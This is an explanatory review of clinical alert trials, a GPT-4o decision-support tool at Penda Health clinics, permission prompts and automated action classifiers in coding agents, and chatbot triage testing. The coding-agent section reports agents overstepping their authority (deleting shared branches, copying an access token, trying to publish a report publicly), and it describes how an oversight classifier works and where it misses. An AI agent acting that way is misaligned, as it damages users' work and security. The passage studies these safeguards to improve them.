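In his talk, Wilson proposed four conditions for any alert: the clinician must not already know about the problem, must care about it, and must have a specific action to take, and that action must improve the outcome. Even an almost perfectly accurate alert can fail. The first Yale alert notified clinicians of a problem but gave no advice on what to do, so the team added advice in its next two trials.

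*A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) enrolled 5,060 patients with kidney injury who were taking at least one of three types of drug that may affect the kidneys: anti-inflammatory painkillers, certain blood pressure drugs, and acid reducers (proton pump inhibitors). The alert named the patient's drugs, prompted the clinician to consider whether each was needed, and linked to the screen for stopping them. It appeared when the clinician opened the order-entry tab, closer to the moment of decision than the first alert.

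The third trial replaced the automatic advice with recommendations written by people. According to its public dataset, *Data from: Early, individualized recommendations* (2026), a physician and a pharmacist reviewed each of 4,003 patients' charts and wrote individual recommendations, typically three per patient. Software then randomly determined whether each note was delivered. Because the experts also wrote advice for the patients whose notes were withheld, the researchers could see how much of it clinicians would have carried out without being told.

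| What clinicians received | Advised action within 24 hours, intervention v usual care | Worsening, dialysis or death, intervention v usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | None specified | 21.3% v 20.9% |
| Names of drugs to reconsider | 61.1% v 55.9% stopped a drug | 23.1% v 25.3% |
| Individual expert advice | 33.8% v 24.3% of recommendations carried out | 19.8% v 18.4% |

Specific advice changed what clinicians did, but none of the differences in patients' outcomes was statistically significant. The drug alert came closest, with a relative risk of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.01), which is compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or no benefit.

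The results for individual drugs show that an alert can recommend a specific action and still achieve little. Guidelines clearly recommend stopping anti-inflammatory painkillers, but clinicians already did so for 79% of patients without an alert, which left little room for improvement. Clinicians stopped the blood pressure drugs more often with the alert (71% against 62%), but patients fared no better. Those drugs may protect the kidneys in one way and strain them in another.

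Patients on proton pump inhibitors fared better with alerts. The main outcome occurred in 27% of them, compared with 31% in usual care. But Wilson and colleagues estimated that stopping the drug accounted for only about 11% of that effect, and they treat such subgroup results as exploratory.

The drug alert trial could not test whether alerts were dangerous at non-teaching hospitals. After an interim analysis found no harm elsewhere, the team asked to include the two hospitals where more patients had died, but the ethics board refused. The board also limited how strongly the alert could urge clinicians to stop a drug. Both decisions protected patients from a possible risk, but they left the most worrying result of the first trial unexplained.

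In the third trial, 78% of the 188 clinicians who answered a survey found the expert advice helpful, which is a reason not to judge alerts by users' satisfaction alone. The advice most often led to extra tests and medication changes, and it made little difference to how clinicians managed fluids. Better choices about tests and medication may not alter the course of an injury that has already begun.

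Other studies give mixed support to combining alerts with advice. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies and found no clear effect on deaths. Kidney injury worsened less often when the alert came with recommendations or a set of treatment steps (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93), but randomized and non-randomized studies gave significantly different results for this outcome. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 2,208 patients in China to an alert combined with advice or to usual care, and found that the combination changed treatment but not outcomes. Wilson and colleagues cite a more successful programme in children that targeted kidney-damaging drugs, but it was a quality improvement project without random assignment.

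If treatment after the injury comes too late, an earlier alert might help. In *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026) used a machine-learning score to find 180 patients at risk before their creatinine rose. Within six hours, a kidney specialist saw half of these patients and spoke to their clinical teams. Their creatinine rose no less than that of patients in usual care. The trial was too small to detect modest effects on serious outcomes. Clinicians were also less likely to follow these specialists' recommendations than those from consultations in the usual care group. In usual care, the clinical team had requested the consultation, and doctors may be more willing to follow advice they have asked for.

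## A language model that warns clinicians in Kenyan primary care

Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, gave clinicians a button that sent their notes on a patient to a large language model for comment, but found in 2024 that they didn't always use it. In January 2025 it introduced a version that checks every visit automatically and marks each response green, yellow or red. Penda calls both versions AI Consult, and both use OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to OpenAI, Penda built the tool and the two organizations studied it together.

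Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and then treat people of all ages. Rule-based reminders and other quality-improvement work had already raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90%, but the reminders covered only some common conditions. A language model can cover any complaint because it works from the clinician's free-text notes.

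### Advice on request

Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use of the button rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Clinicians used it mainly for difficult or unclear cases and often skipped it when a case looked familiar. The button therefore gave little protection against mistakes that a clinician did not suspect.

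Clinicians did not always act on advice they had asked for, either. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits at which a clinician had pressed the button. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response.

The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 of the responses (7.8%). Clinicians adopted at least part of it in 67 of those cases (58%), but followed only about 22% of beneficial advice. This comparison may exaggerate how readily clinicians accepted bad advice. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that the model had mostly endorsed or failed to correct mistakes already in the notes. A clinician could "follow" such advice by doing nothing, whereas helpful advice usually called for a change.

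### What each colour demands

The automatic version runs whenever a clinician finishes typing in one of five parts of the record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications) and moves on. The model receives what the clinician has recorded about the visit so far, along with instructions that include facts about Penda's clinics, a summary of clinical guidelines, and sample responses of each colour. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

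Suppose a mother brings in a four-year-old boy with a cough. The clinical officer enters the complaint and the boy's temperature, pulse and breathing rate. The model finds nothing wrong, and the officer sees a green tick that needs no response.

The officer then describes the cough and the examination but forgets to record how long the boy has been ill. A yellow bell appears, which the officer can ignore or click to read the suggestion. The officer clicks, asks the mother, and adds that the cough began three days ago.

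Finally, the officer diagnoses a cold and prescribes an antibiotic. A red pop-up appears with an explanation that antibiotics do not treat colds and a suggestion to remove the drug. The officer must acknowledge the pop-up before continuing, but can still keep the prescription. If the officer removes it, the model checks the record again and will probably return green or yellow.

Yellow is therefore a passive alert and red an interruptive one, and there is no hard stop. The tiers resemble those in Boston, but the model chooses a colour for each case, whereas a committee in Boston assigned each drug pair to a tier in advance. Penda changes what triggers a red alert by rewriting the model's instructions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes several such changes. In early tests, the model raised too many red alerts about missing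 details of the patient's history, so Penda made that threshold more lenient. It kept red for missing vital signs, which clinicians need to choose tests and make a diagnosis.

Penda also needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the model when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change, much as the Boston clinicians had already filled in an order before its alert appeared. In another early design, acknowledging one red alert triggered a new check of unfinished notes, which could produce another red alert. Penda added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert was coming.

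### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the automatic version at 15 clinics from January 30 to April 18, 2025. Penda randomly assigned about half the clinicians in each clinic to see the model's responses. For the rest, the model ran silently, and the software logged what it would have shown. The paper's summary reports 39,849 visits, but the two groups (20,589 with the tool and 18,990 without) add up to 39,579.

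A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They did not know which clinicians had the tool or what the study was about. They scored history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a score of 1 or 2 as an error. The main analysis covered the seven weeks from March 1, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool.

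| Type of error | Relative reduction, first month (95% confidence interval) | Relative reduction, main period (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5% to 27.3%) | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7% to 23.6%) | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

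In the main period, raters found one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits when clinicians had the tool, and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

The error rates are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a visit contained an error, measured by kappa, was between 0.22 and 0.29, far below the 0.79 to 0.97 in the override studies that Poly and colleagues collected. But the raters did not know which group a visit belonged to, so their disagreements are more likely to have hidden part of a real difference than to have created a false one.

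More seriously, the raters saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect better record-keeping. Record-keeping less easily explains why raters also found fewer inappropriate medications in the tool group, although a fuller note can make the same prescription look better justified.

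Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Most of the difference came from visits in which the model ran many times, which suggests that clinicians spent the extra minutes dealing with its responses.

### Red alerts left unresolved

Penda measured whether clinicians heeded the tool mainly by how often a visit was "left in red", meaning that the model's last response on at least one part of the record was red. This measure has two advantages over an ordinary override rate. The model rechecks the record after any change, so clicking past an alert does not count as resolving it. The silent group also shows how often clinicians fix a problem without seeing an alert.

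At the start of the study, clinicians in both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red. By the end, the rate had fallen to 20% in the group that could see the alerts and was still about 40% in the other group.

Clinicians had only just begun to receive the new alerts, so fatigue from them can't explain the poor response at the start. A more likely reason is that the alerts often arrived late. Penda staff watched clinicians at work and found that many simultaneous requests had slowed the system down. Red alerts were also not reliably visible in the first weeks.

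The share of visits at which the model's first check of any part of the record came back red also fell, from 45% to 35%, in the group with the tool, but stayed between 45% and 50% in the silent group. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that avoided red responses, which would lower the rate without necessarily improving care.

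Even at the lower rate, about one visit in three produced a red alert on a first check. Counting all colours, the model responded about 7.5 times per visit. Some clinicians complained of alert fatigue in a survey, but clinicians as a group responded better over time, whereas Ray and colleagues define fatigue as a decline in response. But the study lasted only 11 weeks, and the decline at UCLA took many months. The clinicians who left the most visits in red had also begun to get worse again by the end.

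The model can be wrong, so an unresolved red alert is not always a mistake. Korom and colleagues checked the model by comparing its final colour for each part of the record with the physicians' ratings, using visits from both groups.

| Type of error | Error rate, left in red | Error rate, left in yellow | Error rate, left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
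| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The raters found a treatment error in about two-thirds of the visits where the model's last response on treatment was red. If the raters were right, these alerts had a much higher positive predictive value than typical drug alerts. But the model also missed many errors, since the raters found a treatment error in a third of the visits where its last response on treatment was green. For tests, the colour did not predict whether the raters would find an error.

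A clinician can also have a good reason to leave an alert unresolved. One complained that the model flagged injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. A clinic that pushed its staff towards zero unresolved alerts would be asking them to do whatever clears the alert, even in cases like this one.

### Coaching and the credit due to the model

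Responses to red alerts improved after Penda changed both the software and the way it managed clinicians. During the first month, engineers made the tool faster, and Penda revised the model's instructions so that it stopped recommending tests the clinics did not have. From March, Penda also coached the clinicians who had the tool. A respected colleague at each clinic showed others how to use it, and managers praised those who used it well. Clinicians saw their own left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their peers, which surprised many of them. Coaches also asked them to write notes during the visit, because some had been finishing them after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

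The silent group received neither the alerts nor this coaching, so the main results show the combined effect of both, and the model may account for only part of it. Penda used the same underlying model in both periods, yet the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were two to three times as large in the second. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that the coaching mattered. It probably did, but by then the tool was also faster and clinicians had more practice with it. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap, so some of the difference could be chance. Separating these influences would require randomly assigning some of the clinicians with the tool to coaching and others to none.

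OpenAI and Penda both had an interest in the study's result. OpenAI funded it, selected the physician raters, and took part in the analysis and reporting, while Penda was evaluating its own tool. Keeping the raters from knowing which group they were rating protects against bias in their ratings, but not against bias in choosing what to measure or emphasize.

Random assignment was a strength, but the groups were uneven, with 57 clinicians who had the tool and 49 who did not, partly because some left before the study began. Both groups worked in the same clinics, so those without the tool could pick up habits from those who had it. One clinician noticed this "ripple effect", which would make the tool look less effective than it was.

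The study found no clear benefit to patients. When Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the tool group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients had outcome data. Whether patients later sought care elsewhere may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received an inappropriate medication were less likely to do so than those who had not (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

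Penda's safety reports include one death in each group. A young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the model produced several red alerts that the clinician was not shown. The other patient was an infant with low oxygen levels. The model recommended oxygen, but the visit was early in the first month and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts. Penda's reviewers thought that following the model's advice might have prevented both deaths. They found no case in which its advice caused harm.

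### A trial of patient outcomes

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes began four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Two physicians who could not see the model's responses judged each possible case.

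Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the tool group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, possibly because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group but 9% of the controls. The researchers estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

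The trial could have detected a halving of treatment failures, but not a modest benefit. Most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, which leaves little room for improvement. Some clinicians in the control group had probably used the tool in the earlier study, and any good habits they kept would narrow the gap between the groups. A 14-day trial can also miss rare benefits. A clinical officer told WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that the tool had helped her find signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home.

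The trial was more independent of OpenAI than the first study. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis, although the company had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

Agweyu and colleagues also asked a panel of Kenyan family physicians to review 1,000 red alerts. The panel judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. They ignored these alerts far less often than hospital clinicians override drug interaction alerts, but the hospital studies had no category for partly following an alert.

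The panel considered the clinicians' decisions about the advice unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians had rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases, so they had followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the unjustified cases. Most of the unjustified decisions therefore seem to be cases where clinicians followed the advice only in part. An acceptance rate that counted any change as a success would not have shown this.

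The trial added no incentives for clinicians to follow the advice, although some had probably received Penda's coaching a few weeks earlier. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits still rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the tool group. Yet the tool made no detectable difference to whether patients with fever received antibiotics correctly, or to whether clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure. The antibiotic comparison covered only 315 patients, so it could have missed a real effect. But we would also expect this contrast if the tool improved the notes more than the care.

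The tool did not appear to cause any serious harm in the trial, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Visits were nearly as quick with the tool as without it, with a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly, and a newer model might give better advice. But clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of red alerts whose advice was already mostly sound. At these clinics, getting clinicians to complete the recommended steps would probably help more than making the advice more accurate.

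## Permission prompts in a coding agent

At Penda's clinics, a person does the work and a language model checks it. Coding agents usually reverse these roles. A coding agent is a program in which a language model carries out a software task largely by itself. It reads and edits the project's files, runs commands on the user's computer, and uses the results to choose its next step. Before a step that could do damage, the program may stop and ask the user to approve it. This permission prompt is a form of escalation, and it interrupts the user much as an interruptive alert interrupts a clinician.

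Much of the published data concerns Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent can read files freely in Manual mode but must get approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. If a user asks it to fix a bug in an online shop, for example, it might read the code, then ask to edit a file, run the tests, install a missing package and run the tests again. A user may face hundreds of these requests in a working day.

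The prompts exist because an agent can overreach, meaning do more than the user authorized. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code, from a shared server. Another copied an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Both agents were pursuing the user's task when they took steps the user had not wanted. Reviewing the finished code may not reveal such mistakes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) notes that a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a secret, without leaving any trace in the code.

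### Approving by habit

In Anthropic's March 2026 figures, Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published that August, reports 97%, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users approve by reflex. Like a high override rate of hospital alerts, a high acceptance rate can't show this by itself, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

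By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Few of these rules were narrow. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed every command that starts a programming language such as Python, which Anthropic considers almost as permissive in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Some of these users may have been working on isolated machines where an agent could do little harm, but probably not all of them were.

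Users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, do something similar. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI allowed all commands beginning with the word "python". The paper argues that frequent prompts can make an agent less safe, because frustrated users choose looser settings.

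The prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 user reports and traced 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains to run. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking permission.

Knowing about the risks does not seem to make developers more careful. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. The share was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who did not. Heavier users may hear of more problems and approve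 more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers reported their own habits, and the sample does not represent developers in general.

None of this shows that scrutiny declines with experience. The Decoder describes Anthropic usage data in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of steps, compared with 5% for new users. Many of them may have switched from approving each step in advance to watching the agent work, which doesn't necessarily mean they paid less attention.

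Better evidence of a decline comes from a related task, reviewing code that agents submit to open-source projects. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and reviewers wrote about a fifth fewer comments on the code in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were probably not becoming more lenient in general. However, the agents received updates during those months, so their code may have improved and deserved more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the code's quality.

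If users approve some prompts out of habit or tiredness, designers should be careful about letting software learn from approvals. A "don't ask again" button can turn one hurried click into a permanent rule. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference.

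### Why users reject more plans than commands

Claude Code also has a planning mode, in which the agent studies the project and writes a plan, and the software normally blocks edits until the user approves it. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, and presents the contrast as evidence that people scrutinize plans more.

They probably do, but part of the gap arises because "reject" means different things in the two prompts. Besides two ways of approving, the plan prompt offers "No, keep planning", which lets the user tell the agent what to change. Someone who wants to change only one step out of ten would choose it. Rejecting a command achieves much less, because the agent may try another command that takes the same approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users say whether they are rejecting one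 action or the whole approach.

A plan also shows more of what users often object to. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A single command rarely reveals a misunderstanding, but a reader can spot one in a plan written in ordinary language.

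Timing probably helps too. A plan arrives when the agent has finished a stage of work and the user expects to read it, often having asked for it. A prompt to approve a command interrupts whatever the user has turned to while the agent works. Hospital clinicians likewise dismissed alerts that appeared when they had opened a chart for another purpose.

Approving plans cannot replace checking actions, though, because agents improvise. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The user would have had no reason to object to a plan to "upload the report".

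### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out how well people catch a dangerous action. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

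Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that approves or blocks actions for the user, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). The company reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, testers and auto mode both rejected 137 commands.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
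|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Based on these numbers, a distracted human would also add little as a second check. Together, testers and auto mode caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the missed commands seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

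Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's performance did not change with session length. The decline among testers is consistent with desensitization, overload, or people learning that every earlier prompt had been harmless. But Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when to insert the command, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for instance by working faster.

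Fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the failure, because even early on testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from other software, or they may not have understood the commands. Limiting each session to a handful of prompts would therefore not have prevented most of these approvals.

### An automated check in place of the user

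Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an option for long tasks, which stall whenever the agent has to wait for approval (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In August the company made it the default for individual and team plans. By November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026).

The design resembles having a pharmacist screen drug alerts before they reach the prescriber. Suppose the agent is fixing the online shop in auto mode. It can read files and edit most project files without a check, because the user can undo the edits with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. Narrow standing rules, such as one that permits the project's test command, still apply. The software suspends the very broad rules that many users had written, because they would let nearly everything through.

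Other actions, including most commands, go to a second language model called the classifier. It receives the user's requests and the actions the agent is trying to take, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision. The classifier first quickly chooses to allow or block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass at this point. If the first answer is to block, the classifier reasons through the same material step by step before deciding.

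The classifier's rules come in two strengths. A few actions, such as sending private code or passwords outside the organization, are hard denials, which the classifier should block even if the user asked for them. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A specific instruction overrides most other rules. For example, the classifier normally blocks a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, but a request to "force-push this branch" does.

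When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue, and the user sees a notification and can retry the action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the software goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. The Philadelphia prescribing block had no similar rule for pausing after repeated blocks.

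The backstop works only if someone is there to answer, but developers also run agents unattended, for example overnight. In the March version, repeated blocks ended an unattended run. In the current version, according to Anthropic, the software still refuses the action but the agent keeps working on the rest of the task.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

In March 2026 Anthropic published separate error rates for the quick first check and for the two stages together. It measured them on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, which it treated as harmless, and on 52 real cases of overreach. The table applies these rates to round numbers.

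| | First stage flags | Second stage still blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 harmless actions | 850 | 40 |
| 100 overreaching actions | 93 | 83 |

The second stage clears 810 of the 850 false alarms, or 95%. It also lets through about 10 overreaching actions that the first stage had caught, so the share of these actions the system misses rises from 6.6% to 17%.

Whether this is a good trade depends partly on how common overreach is. Suppose 10 overreaching actions occur alongside the 10,000 harmless ones. The first stage alone would flag about 859 actions, of which nine would be real overreach, a positive predictive value of 1.1%. A user who had to answer all those prompts would soon learn that nearly all were needless. After the second stage, about 48 actions would still be blocked, eight of them correctly, which raises the positive predictive value to 17%. The base rate is invented, but the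 improvement would be large at any low rate.

A remaining false alarm is also less disruptive than a needless drug alert, because it usually goes to the agent and not to a person. OpenAI's version, Auto-review, can leave the user very few decisions. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area of the computer and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

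Prompts this rare may get more attention than the hundreds they replace, but neither company reports whether users read them more carefully. In Boston, acceptance of drug interaction alerts had fallen, and it recovered only slightly when the number of alerts was halved. The cut in permission prompts is far larger, and each prompt that follows repeated blocks carries more information, because the classifier has already judged several actions unsafe.

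The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from 52 cases, about nine of which were misses. The true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases were also ones that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes), and the classifier took this as permission to force-push. An attentive user could easily have caught the mistake, because only the user knows what the request meant. But the tester study suggests that users who see a prompt for every command are seldom that attentive.

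### How much the comparison proves

Anthropic tested its own product and had a commercial reason to want a good result, since auto mode lets customers run its agent for longer. But the outcome of the tester study left little room for interpretation, because testers either approved or refused one known command. The larger problem is that the testers had no project of their own at stake. A developer who could lose a week's work has more reason to read a prompt, and knows the project well enough to notice when a command does not belong. However, the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated.

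In an independent randomized study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Those who approved each action individually refused 142 of 238 overreaching actions (59.7%), more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study. One likely reason is that each participant saw about seven overreaching actions among the 18, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. In the laboratory experiments on alarms, people also responded more often when more of the alarms were true. The frequency of dangerous actions in real coding is much closer to that in Anthropic's study, but the higher refusal rate here shows that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on what people can catch.

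Among the first 94 participants in the same study, rules that users wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than having them approve each action (95% confidence interval 10 to 40), which is a reason not to rely on users to write the rules.

The tester study also measured only how many dangerous commands were caught, so software that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The low false-alarm rate that makes auto mode usable comes from the March test, which used different actions and an earlier version of the system, so the 89% and the 0.4% are not a single result. The commands in the tester study were also clearly dangerous, and real overreach is often subtler. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's and attributes the difference to a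 fundamentally different workload.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures measure harm more directly than a refusal rate does, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different projects. A language model graded the harm, and the percentages describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily, perhaps because they contained blocked attempts, the lower percentage could partly reflect more harmless sessions among those flagged.

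A better check on each action may not reduce total harm if agents then take more actions. In the tester study, people let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116, about an eighth as many. Auto mode would lose that advantage if it led agents to attempt about eight times as many dangerous actions. That seems unlikely in ordinary use, since business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests, though some companies now leave agents running all night.

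In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and asks for more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

Auto mode is easiest to justify for users who would otherwise click through prompts or switch them off. Anthropic wrote in March that for someone who reviews every action carefully, the 17% miss rate was arguably a step backwards, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to do so when the instructions were ambiguous. Auto mode lets users add rules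 that always bring up a prompt for certain commands, such as those that publish code. A user who adds two or three of these rules will see few enough prompts to read them, but has to know in advance which commands need review.

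## Emergency and crisis messages in health chatbots

A coding agent escalates by asking its user for a decision, whereas a health chatbot escalates by sending the user to someone else. It can advise how soon to get medical care, for example by telling someone with signs of a stroke to go to the emergency department now. It can also show a crisis message that refers a user who mentions suicidal thoughts to a helpline. In ChatGPT, this message can be a "Help is available" banner below the answer, with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline in the United States. Both the advice and the crisis message work like passive alerts.

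### Testing ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later and described the test in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They ran each of the 60 cases in 16 variations, which produced 960 responses. The variations changed the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made care hard to get.

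The prompt required the chatbot to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had set the correct level using clinical guidelines, and for half of the cases they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The table shows the other half, which had a single correct answer. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means recommending more urgent care than needed.

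| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | n/a | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | n/a |

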